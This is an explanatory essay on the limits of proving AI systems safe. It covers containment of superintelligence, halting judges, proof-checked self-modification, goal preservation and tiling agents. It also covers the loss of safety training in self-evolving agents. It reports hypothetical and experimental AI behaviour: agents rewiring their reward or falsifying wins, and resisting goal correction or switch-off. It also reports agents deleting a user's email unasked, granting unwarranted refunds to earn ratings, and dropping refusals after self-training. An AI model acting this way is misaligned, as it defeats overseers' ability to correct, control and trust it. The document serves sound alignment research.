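3. Add a final instruction that does harm, such as switching off a hospital's power. The new program reaches this instruction only if T stops.
4. Give the new program to the harm-checker without running it. If the answer is "harmful", T stops. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.

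Since nobody can solve the halting problem, nobody can have a perfect harm-checker.

Even a very short program can be hard to judge. Suppose T checks each even number above 2 and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. The checker would have to settle the conjecture to work out whether the new program would switch off the hospital's power.

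### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to a superintelligence that people have completely isolated while they decide whether to let it act. They define containment as blocking its actions when they would harm people and allowing them otherwise. This requires a harm-checker, so no algorithm can do it in every case.

The proof so far concerns all programs, and a superintelligence is only one program. Applying the proof to a superintelligence relies on two assumptions. The first is that a superintelligence must be able to run any program that a computer can run, because it has to deal with an arbitrarily complex world. The second is that at least one of its possible actions harms people. Perfectly predicting what it will do would then require perfectly predicting what every program it might run will do.

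They conclude that total containment is impossible, and that at best the error rate could be very small but never zero. They add that people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived, because Rice's theorem also rules out a general test for superintelligence.

A checker that must make some errors can still block every harmful program if it is allowed to reject some harmless ones. For example, it could reject every program that contains an instruction to switch off the hospital's power. It would then reject some harmless programs, including those that never reach the instruction, but it would not need to solve the halting problem.

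A cautious checker rejects some programs that people would have wanted. In the extreme case, a checker that rejects every program is safe but useless. The number of useful programs a good cautious checker would reject depends on the task and on how engineers write the programs. Rice's theorem does not determine that number.

### What people can still prove

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge objected that people need to check only the programs they intend to run, not arbitrary ones. It gave the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which can be checked. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also write programs to be easier to check, and they have proved that an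 entire operating system was correctly implemented.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but doubt that such a restricted system could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER replies that even an AI that outperformed people at all their usual tasks would not need to run arbitrary programs. A person with a pencil and enough paper could follow any program's instructions, but people choose what to calculate for a reason.

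This reply is weaker for AI agents that write and run their own code. Their developers cannot list the programs in advance, so they need a way to limit what any of those programs can do.

A lift controller shows how such a limit can work. It tracks whether the doors are open and whether the lift is moving, and it accepts four commands. The lift starts stationary with its doors closed, and it must never move with them open.

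| Current state | "Open doors" | "Close doors" | "Go" | "Stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed and still | Open and still | No change | Closed and moving | No change |
| Closed and moving | No change | No change | No change | Closed and still |
| Open and still | No change | Closed and still | No change | No change |

None of the twelve entries leads to "open and moving". Every command therefore leaves the lift in one of the three states in the table, and the next command starts from there. Twelve checks are enough to prove that no sequence of commands, however long, can make the lift move with its doors open. If the designer had let the doors open while the lift was moving, the same checks would have revealed the error.

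The proof doesn't depend on what sends the commands. An AI that runs arbitrary programs could choose them, and it might be impossible to predict which floor the lift would visit next. But as long as the AI can send only these four commands, the lift will not move with its doors open.

The proof covers only the controller's design, so a broken door sensor could still cause an accident. It also covers only one kind of harm. The AI could trap passengers by never sending "open doors", and the designer would need another rule to prevent that.

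Larger systems are much harder to check this way, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. Twenty bits allow about a million states, and 100 bits allow more than 10³⁰. Engineers therefore look for designs in which a few simple parts enforce the important limits, so they don't have to examine every state of the whole system.

Alfonseca and colleagues use a puzzle about simple idealised computers to argue that superintelligence would be harder still. A "busy beaver" is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among machines with the same number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, and when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody had settled the question even for machines with five states. An online collaboration did so in 2024, with a computer-checked proof. Undecidability allows people to settle each size separately,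 but it means that their methods must become more complex without limit as the machines grow.

They think it reasonable to expect that a superintelligence, with far more states, would be harder to judge than any of these machines. But how hard a program is to judge depends on its design as well as its size. The few lines of code that test Goldbach's conjecture are harder to judge than a very long program that can only print text.

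### Ordinary software and other impossibility results

Rice's theorem applies to ordinary software as much as to AI. Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove that opening an app on a smartphone won't lead to a nuclear war, but people use their phones every day. A web browser can run programs written by strangers without having to predict everything they will do, because it protects the user mainly by restricting their access to the rest of the computer.

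The theorem also applies to programs that never learn or change, so it gives no reason to think that adaptation or creativity makes safety harder to prove. Alfonseca and colleagues do say that learning makes an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and that the practical safety of smartphones may not carry over to a superintelligence. Both claims are plausible, but they are about how such systems would behave in practice, and computability theory cannot settle them.

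*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than 40 results and conjectures that might limit AI or people's control of it, and assesses whether each has a proof. Some, such as Rice's theorem, concern what people can deduce. Others concern what people can learn from limited experience, or whether they can tell apart systems that look the same from outside, satisfy several aims at once, or find an answer with the computing power they have.

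"Impossibility Results in AI: A Survey" counts the undecidability of containment as proved and treats it as a consequence of Rice's theorem. It is more cautious about stronger claims, noting that nobody has shown it is impossible to switch off an intelligent agent, except under limited assumptions. Yampolskiy, one of the survey's co-authors, has a proof of uncontrollability that uses the order "Disobey!", but the survey says it holds only "under degenerate conditions" and would apply equally to controlling a person, or even oneself. The survey concludes that limits on deduction rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security.

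Some of these results depend heavily on definitions. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) argue in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that a system cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and an AGI as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. Under this definition, a system that fails at even one task people can do is not an AGI, but it could still be human-like. In a later paper, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, they replace the term "safety" with "accuracy", which better describes never making a false claim.

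*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (Hernández-Espinosa et al., 2026) uses Turing's theorem and Gödel's work on unprovable mathematical statements to make the broader claim that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. But, as with the lift, unpredictable behaviour can still stay within predictable limits.

### Systems that always halt

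In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem but think developers can avoid the problem by design. They would build AI from parts that engineers have proved safe, and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. They would also require the whole system to halt within a limited number of steps.

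Halting matters because a system that never halts gives no final output to judge. Once the system has stopped, a second program, which Melo and colleagues call a judge, can examine the output and replace it with a harmless default if it is unacceptable. People would only have to recognise an unacceptable result, not predict what the system will produce.

A language model already halts after each reply, because its software cuts the reply off at a maximum length. But an agent may call the model repeatedly until it marks the task as finished, which might never happen. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that covers the whole process and eventually forces the agent into a final state it cannot leave.

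Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a goal that includes a penalty that grows over time and eventually exceeds any possible reward for continuing. This is less reliable than a counter because it works only if the system pursues the goal its designers wrote down, which is what the researchers want to verify.

Whether a program is ever harmful can be undecidable even if the program always halts. Suppose a program takes any number n as input, runs T for n steps, and does harm if T has stopped by then. This program always halts, but it does harm for some n if and only if T eventually stops, so deciding whether it is ever harmful would again require solving the halting problem. To rule this out, the designer must also limit the size of the input or set one maximum number of steps for all inputs.

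Melo and colleagues use inputs of a fixed length in their main example. Safety is then decidable in theory, because there are finitely many inputs to test. A computer could test all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of a 32-bit input. But a message of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible values, a number with more than 2,400 digits, and nobody could ever finish testing them. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a judge, which only has to check the outputs that the system actually produces.

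Somebody still has to write the judge, a problem Melo and colleagues leave aside. They accept that a system that always halts is not necessarily aligned with what people want. An agent that must stop after an hour can do a great deal of harm in its first minute, so the judge would have to check each action before it took effect. Even then, it might miss harm from a series of actions that are each acceptable on their own.

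A human-like AI might need to work on a task for months. Its operators could restart it whenever it halted and give it the notes from its last session, but the restarts would form a new loop with no limit. Before each restart, the operators could at least check what the system had done.

### Whether safety survives the next change

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that Melo and colleagues have only moved the problem. His paper is a single-author preprint from June 2026, whereas the papers by Melo and colleagues and by Alfonseca and colleagues appeared in peer-reviewed journals. He builds on well-established theorems, but his new claims have not had the same scrutiny, and one of the most important does not follow from the proof he gives for it.

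Gumbau's reply uses a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can determine, for every statement in standard logic, whether it is true of all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects and the relations between them, such as an office network. Checking a statement against a single structure is still possible. For example, anyone can find out whether "every computer has a backup" is true of a particular office network by going through its computers one by one.

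The proof again relies on the halting problem. For any program, we can write a statement that describes a complete run, from the first step to the step at which the program stops. A finite structure can match this statement only if the program stops. A procedure that could always tell whether some finite structure matches a given statement would therefore solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying AI might turn into any finite system, so a safety guarantee would have to cover all of them. This is true only if the AI can grow without limit. If its developers cap its memory, it has a finite number of possible configurations, though usually far too many to check individually. Trakhtenbrot's theorem also doesn't rule out proving particular statements about systems of every size, as the twelve checks do for command sequences of every length.

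Gumbau adds that even one finite system can be too complicated to check. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions, so nobody can examine them all to find the best move in each. But a much simpler rule may be enough for safety. A programmer can ensure that a chess program makes only legal moves, even if they don't know whether any of those moves are good.

His most original claim is about self-modification. He imagines a rule that turns each version of a system into the next one, and asks whether the system's status as safe or unsafe stays the same after an update. Under certain technical conditions, including that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, he proves that no procedure can answer this question for every program. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the effect of the update.

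From this he concludes that even if people know a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether it will still be safe after its next change. But his proof depends on the difficulty of distinguishing a safe program that the change will make unsafe from an unsafe program that will stay unsafe. Anyone who already knows that the current version is safe can distinguish them.

His own example has this problem. He counts a program as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and he considers an update that removes the answers to all inputs except one. If people don't know whether the current version is safe, they cannot always tell whether the update will change that. If they know it is safe, they can tell, because this update makes every safe program unsafe.

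A weaker claim is true. For some update rules, no procedure can always predict whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after the update. Suppose a safe program stores another program, T, but never runs it, and the update produces a new version that runs T and then does harm. The present version is safe whatever T is, but the new version is harmful only if T stops. Always predicting whether safety will survive the update would therefore require solving the halting problem, which no procedure can do for every program. Developers can avoid such update rules by not letting a new version run whatever code the old one has stored.

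### Does certification require a narrow system?

Gumbau concludes that only narrow AI can have a permanent safety certificate. "Narrow" here means that the system's behaviour has stopped changing, not that its abilities or domain are limited. A general chatbot with fixed weights and code would be narrow in this sense, while a thermostat that kept learning would not.

The chatbot would still be narrow if it learned a new game during a conversation, because Gumbau treats a program's behaviour as its complete set of responses to possible inputs. A fixed program can respond differently as a conversation gets longer without changing that set. So even if his conclusion were correct, it would allow much of the adaptation that human-like AI needs. Being narrow in this sense would not make a system safe either, because Rice's theorem also applies to programs that never change.

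The lift is a counterexample to his conclusion. Even if the AI that sends the commands retrains itself every night, the lift will never move with its doors open, as long as the AI's updates cannot alter the controller. People can therefore prove that a system will always meet a safety condition even though its behaviour keeps changing.

Gumbau partly accepts this when he discusses shielding, in which a simple monitor restricts what an AI can do. He says his theorem may not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, although the system would lose some of its ability to improve itself. How much it loses depends on what the monitor forbids. The AI operating the lift, for example, could still improve its choice of floors indefinitely.

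Gumbau makes a stronger case against relying on tests. Any finite set of tests leaves some inputs untested, so a program can pass them all and behave badly on every other input. Even if engineers add more tests after every update, the bad behaviour can shift each time to inputs the tests still don't cover, and the system will pass at every stage without ever being safe. He does not claim this is likely to happen by accident, but the possibility means that a perfect test record cannot prove safety.

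This result applies to checks that only observe a system's responses to a limited set of inputs. The proof about the lift is instead based on the controller's rules, so it also covers untested sequences of commands.

He also formalizes Yampolskiy's regress of supervisors and argues that a supervisor less capable than the AGI would always miss something. But the lift controller enforces its limit without any information about the AI's plans.

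### Refusing changes without a proof

Developers could also require a proof of safety before every change. The system would propose each new version with a proof that the new version obeys certain limits, and a small, fixed program would check the proof. If the proof was missing or wrong, the old version would stay in place.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, because each step must follow from earlier steps by known rules. Rice's theorem does not rule out such checking, because the checker never has to decide whether a program without a proof is safe. If the first version obeys the safety limits and every replacement must come with a valid proof that it does too, every version that runs will obey them.

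Gumbau objects that a series of separate certificates does not add up to a guarantee about the future. He is right that nobody can know in advance whether the next version will pass. But people don't need to know this, because if it fails, the system they have already checked keeps running. They do have to wait for the result before starting the new version, or they will be running an unchecked system in the meantime.

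This approach would also block good changes. Gumbau points out that a system would have to give up safe actions whose proofs are too complex, and the same is true of safe updates. For a large neural network, that might be almost all safe updates. For example, nobody knows how to prove that a new version won't mislead customers, because that would require a precise definition of misleading someone and a way to derive the system's behaviour from billions of weights.

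A proof is also only as reliable as its description of the world. In addition, a system that could rewrite the proof checker could make it approve anything. Developers can prevent this by keeping the checker out of the system's reach, but then the system cannot improve the part that decides which improvements to accept. If they let it replace the checker, it needs a reason to trust the proofs its successor will accept.

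## Can a system that modifies itself keep its goals?

A fixed proof checker protects a safety rule only while the system cannot replace the checker. Developers would need this protection less if the system had its own reasons to keep the rule. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change. It called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

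Omohundro describes a system's goals with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher for outcomes the system prefers. A system that can modify itself judges any change to this function by its current goals. A future version with different goals would usually do less to achieve the current ones, so the system keeps them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

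A system may still accept new goals if refusing would serve its present goals even less. A system that had become very poor might take payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. The robot's owner could threaten to switch it off unless it accepted checkers as its new goal. But the threat would also give the robot a reason to disable the switch, if it could reach it.

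### Three ways to judge a change of goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument and finds cases where it fails. At each step in the paper's model, an agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will use from the next step on, which can be its current one or any other. Real systems have fewer opportunities to change themselves.

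Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility function is simply to count that reward. The designer expects it to look for good moves. Instead it finds a bug in the interface, which lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future:

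- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how its changed self would play.

Suppose each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so that a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10. Suppose also that the agent expects an average utility of 0.5 per step while it tries to win, and 0.01 once it no longer cares about winning.

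| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Types it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.1 | Keeps its goal |

After typing the command, the hedonistic agent has nothing left to gain from chess. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no such motive, but it could accidentally ruin its own code because it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

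Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present utility function. Their proof that such an agent is safe works from each version to the next. Suppose the present version always takes the best action as judged by the original goal. Choosing the next version is part of that action. A candidate that would act worse in some situation it might meet has a lower expected value than one that would act well, so the present version rejects it. The next version therefore also takes the best actions, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. The agent can still make useful changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

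The "only if" half is less well supported. Everitt and colleagues show that hedonistic and ignorant agents can go wrong, but they don't examine every other way an agent might value the future.

The theorem also assumes an agent that chooses perfectly and knows what each change will do. An agent that prefers to keep its goals can still lose them through changes it doesn't choose or notice. For example, the OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's email had lost its instruction to ask first without deciding to drop it.

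The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its evidence. A realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone, but it might alter the chess program to report a win after every move. Because its goal was to collect reward, it would have kept that goal intact without playing any meaningful chess.

### When the original goal is wrong

In this theorem, "harmless" means harmless according to the original utility function. If that function contains a mistake, a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. Suppose a company tells an agent to empty its inbox as fast as possible and then realises that it should keep legal notices. A corrected agent would empty the inbox more slowly, so the uncorrected agent has a reason to prevent the correction. The stability that protects a good goal therefore also reduces the designers' control, because control includes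 being able to correct the system.

Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem for agents that are supposed to learn what people want. If learning changes the agent's utility function, an early version can foresee that later versions will pursue something else, so it would rather turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. A realistic agent may also rewrite itself to stop exploring. It needs to try unfamiliar actions to discover how the world works, but doing so usually lowers its expected utility.

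Designers could avoid some of this by giving the system a fixed goal that depends on what it learns. An employee can keep the aim of doing what the manager asks even though the requests change every week. An agent with that aim would not have to change its utility function when its instructions changed, so it would have no reason to resist new ones. But it might find it easier to influence the manager's requests than to carry them out. The designers would have to define which requests count and which ways of obtaining them to prohibit as manipulation.

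### Trusting a successor's reasoning

A system can try to keep its goals and still fail, because it cannot predict what a new version will do. The Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, addresses this problem by rewriting its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. But it can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that finds and accepts proofs, so it may have to decide whether to trust a new version's reasoning.

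In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward way to formalise this runs into a difficulty of the kind Gödel discovered in mathematics. Suppose agent A takes an action only after proving that it is safe, and the action in question is building agent B, which will follow the same rule and reason from the same axioms.

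1. A can prove that B will act only after B has proved the action safe.
2. To conclude that B's actions will be safe, A also has to know that what B proves is true.
3. B reasons from A's axioms, so A would have to prove that its own proofs can be trusted.
4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, prevents this. A consistent system of this kind can prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.

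A can therefore trust B only with actions that A has already proved safe. This defeats the purpose of building B, which was to handle situations A had not worked through.

A could instead build a successor with weaker axioms. Such axioms can be arranged in levels, with the ordinary axioms of arithmetic at level 0 and each higher level adding the assumption that everything provable at the level below is true. An agent at level 10 can trust a successor at level 9, which can trust one at level 8. The tenth successor is at level 0 and cannot trust another agent that reasons as strongly as itself. Steunebrink was worried about this progressive loss of trust.

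*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, includes the wider problem under the name "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Soares and Fallenstein also wrote a paper about it in 2015. An agent cannot predict every decision of a smarter successor, because it would then be just as smart. So it has to judge the successor in general terms, for example by its goals and its rules for accepting evidence. Proof-based agents are a useful model of this because a proof can cover actions that nobody has listed.

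Researchers disagree about how much the obstacle matters for real systems. It applies to agents that insist on certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, since such an agent can build a successor that it considers 99 per cent reliable. Armstrong did not show that these agents would preserve their properties. *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic results of that sort for agents that maximise expected utility using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before seeing its evidence.

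Even a small risk of losing the original goal adds up over many replacements. If each replacement independently has a 1 per cent chance of losing the goal, the goal has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 replacements. Keeping it through a long series requires either a far lower risk at each step or somebody outside the series who can notice a failure and repair it.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Seeking Collaborators* would rather avoid the problem by keeping a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that the AI never rewrites. The rest could still become very powerful. This is the same compromise as AERA's fixed executive or a proof checker the system can't modify. Nobody knows how much of a disadvantage it would be for a very capable system, but a developer can start with a fixed part without first solving the harder problem.

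### Learning after many changes

Most systems that now modify themselves keep a change if it raises a test score, without proving anything about the change. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when such a system can still learn reliably from its data. A series of changes that each raise the score could make the system so flexible that a good score is no longer evidence that it has learned.

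In their example, a learner has to label numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative. It evaluates a polynomial, such as 2 + 3x − x², at each number and uses the sign of the result as the label. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients that the learner can adjust, so this one, of degree 2, has three. The learner may raise the degree by one whenever doing so improves its score. A higher degree never makes the best possible fit worse, because the learner can set the new coefficient to zero.

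A polynomial with 1,000 coefficients can fit any labels on 1,000 distinct points. If a coin toss decides each label, the learner can still get all 1,000 right, but it has only memorised them and will be right about half the time on new points. A polynomial with four coefficients can change sign at most three times, so it can produce only about 332 million of the more than 10³⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 points. If it fits nearly all the labels, that is good evidence of a real pattern.

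The standard measure of this flexibility, or capacity, is the VC dimension, the largest number of points for which a family of rules can produce every possible labelling. For polynomials with 1,000 coefficients, it is 1,000. Wang and colleagues combine all the families of rules that a self-modifying learner could reach under its own policy for accepting changes. They prove that guarantees of learning survive self-modification if and only if this combined family has bounded capacity. A guarantee means that, whatever process produces the data, enough examples will very probably lead the learner to a rule almost as good as the best one available.

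Limiting each version separately isn't enough. If each version of a learner contains just one rule, no version has any flexibility. But the learner can still memorise random labels if it can go through unlimited versions and stop at one that fits the data. The same thing can happen with a coding agent that keeps adding templates, planners and repair steps until its program passes the visible tests. Each addition looks justified, but together they may let the agent pass those tests with a program that fails on everything else.

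Wang and colleagues propose a "two-gate" rule to prevent this. The learner accepts a change only if it passes both gates:

1. **Validation.** The new version must make fewer errors on separate data that it did not train on, by a margin large enough to rule out luck.
2. **Capacity.** The new version's rules must belong to a larger family that somebody fixed in advance, with a capacity suited to the amount of training data.

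Suppose the validation data give the error rate of every rule in the fixed family to within 2 percentage points, and the designers want each change to bring a real improvement of at least 1 point. They must therefore require a measured improvement of at least 5 points. If the old version's measured error is 20 per cent, its true error might be 18. A new version measured at 15 per cent might truly be at 17, which is still 1 point better. Since each accepted change lowers the true error by at least 1 point, a learner that starts with a true error of 20 per cent can accept at most 15 changes if the best rule in the family has an error of 5 per cent.

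The capacity gate makes the first gate trustworthy. The learner can reuse the validation data for every change because the margin already allows for every rule in the fixed family. If the designers adjust the family or the margin after looking at those data, they need fresh data or a special method for reusing the old data.

The learner must also be unable to weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues point out that a system that benefits from passing a gate may face pressure to relax it, and that a second gate protecting the first would also need protection. They suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to a gate to preserve the capacity limit. They do not claim to have solved the regress. Pu and colleagues raise the same concern about existing systems, whose scores may rise only because the systems have changed how they measure success.

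In practice, the theorem's condition is both too lenient and too strict. It is too lenient because any real computer has limited memory, which bounds the capacity of every model it can run. A model that fits in one gigabyte has a VC dimension of at most about eight billion, which satisfies the condition but guarantees little to a learner with a thousand examples. The condition is too strict because large neural networks often do well on new data even though they have enough capacity to memorise random labels. A system can lose a guarantee that covers every possible source of data and still learn well from the data it encounters.

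More importantly, the theorem concerns learnability, not values. A system that predicts which customers are easiest to mislead could pass both gates with every update while getting better at this harmful task. The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each comes from the same unchanging source and none affects the others. An agent that acts in the world changes what it will see next, so its data seldom meet this condition.

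Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, extend the argument to human correction. They call a self-modifying agent "teachable" if new human information can still change its beliefs and decisions after any series of changes its developers permit. An agent might stop being teachable without wanting to resist correction. For example, if people give ten corrections to the learner with 1,000 coefficients, it can fit all ten as special cases and barely change its other answers. It would then look obedient without having learned the general point.

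An agent can also go wrong in the opposite direction, by discarding concepts that don't help its score. If it can no longer represent consent, it cannot learn much from a correction about consent. Or it might gradually give less weight to human feedback while continuing to learn from task rewards. Wang and colleagues present these mainly as hypotheses, but they also report a small artificial experiment in which competence hardly changed while corrections lost much of their effect. They recommend testing how much a small batch of corrections changes an agent's overall behaviour, and keeping some of its capacity to adapt in reserve for future corrections. Omohundro's argument is limited as reassurance because an agent could preserve a mistaken goal, but such an agent would fail these tests.

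### Whether an AI would refuse to build a stronger one

A system that cannot be sure its successor will share its goals might decide not to build one. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) makes this argument about an AI whose only goal is to produce paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used such an AI to show how a harmless-sounding goal could lead a superintelligence to take everything people need.

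Gans, an economist, models a "jungle" economy in which the stronger can take all the resources of the weaker. In his definition, an agent faces a control problem if it switches on an AI that has different interests, wants more resources than the agent could spare, and is stronger. People would face this problem with a powerful paperclip AI. Gans argues that the paperclip AI would face it as well, given two assumptions:

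1. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals.
2. To gain power, it needs an AI that specialises in accumulating power.

Suppose the paperclip AI has enough metal for a million paperclips. If it switches on a power-accumulating AI, that AI will take the metal to gain more power, leaving none for paperclips. So the paperclip AI doesn't switch it on. It will still use AIs that do research, because in the model they have no power to take anything. Without power of its own, the paperclip AI has to trade for resources, and people are no worse off for its existence.

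Gans discusses two objections. The first is that the paperclip AI might give its helper the goal of collecting resources and handing them over. He replies that the helper could never be certain it had collected enough, or that nobody would need it again, so it would keep accumulating power and hold on to resources the paperclip AI wanted. The second is that an AI might improve itself directly and remain committed to its original goal. Gans leaves open whether this is possible and accepts that the danger would return if it is.

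The second objection is serious because Gans's first assumption does not fit how AI systems already change. In the experiment that Huxiu describes, a model edited its own weights without needing a separate AI with another goal. An AI could also run more copies of itself. Each copy would have the same goal of making paperclips, so the first condition for a control problem would be missing. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent is the integrated system that Gans worries about, because it can change itself freely and keep its goal. An AI that is better at preserving its goals has less reason for the restraint that Gans predicts.

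His conclusion also depends on the helper being certain to take everything. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that it will stay loyal and bring back enough metal for a billion paperclips. Switching it on would then produce an expected ten million paperclips, compared with one million from leaving it off. An AI that maximised the expected number would switch it on.

The model also requires a cleaner separation between research and power than is possible. A research AI that discovers a cheaper way to make chips, or a flaw in widely used software, gives its owner power without having that as its goal. The argument doesn't rule out a person switching on a power-accumulating AI directly. An AI with rivals might also take the risk, for the same competitive reasons as human developers.

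## What happens to safety training when agents keep learning

An AI system can lose its safe behaviour without choosing to change its goals. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request to write a computer virus. This safety training adjusts the same weights that the model uses for everything else, so later learning may weaken its effect. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how well safe behaviour survives in self-evolving agents, which are built on a language model and update themselves from experience.

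The researchers looked at four things such an agent can change: its model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the order in which it calls the model and combines the answers. They tried to corrupt the agents in only one test, where they hid malicious code in software the agents were asked to use.

### Training on self-made problems

In a method called Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. Shao and colleagues tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training:

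| Model | Safe responses to 400 harmful requests | Refusals to write malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.0% → 59.5% | Not tested |
| 14B base | 64.8% → 57.0% | Not tested |
| 7B coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

They also repeated the training on the two 7B models for 200 steps and tested safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, and no single step accounted for the decline.

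These models were not very safe to begin with, because a base model is trained to predict text but has not had the usual training to act as an assistant and refuse harmful requests. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a finished chatbot would keep its safety training. There is better evidence from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had been through such training, which also became less safe after learning from planning tasks in model-generated environments.

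Another agent, which operates a computer by clicking and typing, practised on tasks chosen to match its current ability. Afterwards it completed the unsafe action in 55.3 per cent of test cases, up from 39.5 per cent. Some of this increase may just reflect greater competence, since the agent's success rate on ordinary word-processing tasks rose from 4.4 to 31.8 per cent, and an agent that can barely use a program can't do much harm with it. But competence does not explain why it stopped refusing. When asked after training to insert a horrific picture into a video to startle viewers, it began the edit, although it had previously refused this kind of request.

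### Learning from notes and ratings

An agent can also come to refuse fewer harmful requests while its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on 50 real software problems over three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without its notes and 54.4 per cent with them. Successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The remaining quarter of requests made with the notes led to neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

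The notes made the agent better at its real job, raising its success rate on 50 software problems from 46 to 60 per cent. Its owner could restore the old refusals by deleting the notes, but would lose that improvement.

In another experiment, the researchers gave seven models a short record of three successes and three failures from past work in sales, customer service, medicine or finance. In customer service, "success" meant a satisfaction score of at least 90. When one customer asked about the exchange policy, a model gave a refund because refunds had earned high scores in the past. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the role of a medical adviser, told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user who had been shot to call the emergency services, even though such advice had earned low scores in its record.

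In one run of 40 cases, GPT-5 gave an unsafe response in 14 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39 when given the records. Without them, no model gave an unsafe response. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so this shows that models will follow a bad lesson, but not that they would learn it for themselves.

A longer simulation gives some evidence that they would. An agent based on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and kept its own record. Its answers to ten test questions stayed about as safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it came to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Ten questions are too few for the exact timing to mean much, but the agent's logs support this explanation.

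### Tools and workflows

Agents can also write tools and reuse them later. For example, an agent might write a program that unpacks archives, then use it on an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. In 25 tests of this kind, eight models behaved unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average. When Shao and colleagues asked agents to turn software with hidden malicious code into a tool, the best of six models refused only 7.28 per cent of the time. These are serious weaknesses, but neither test compares an agent's behaviour before and after further learning, so the insecure programming may have nothing to do with lost safety training.

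The workflow experiment used an automatic search to find the best way to use Qwen2.5-72B on coding problems. The search selected a method that asks the model three times and combines the results. Accuracy rose from 81.6 to 93.3 per cent, but the refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent.

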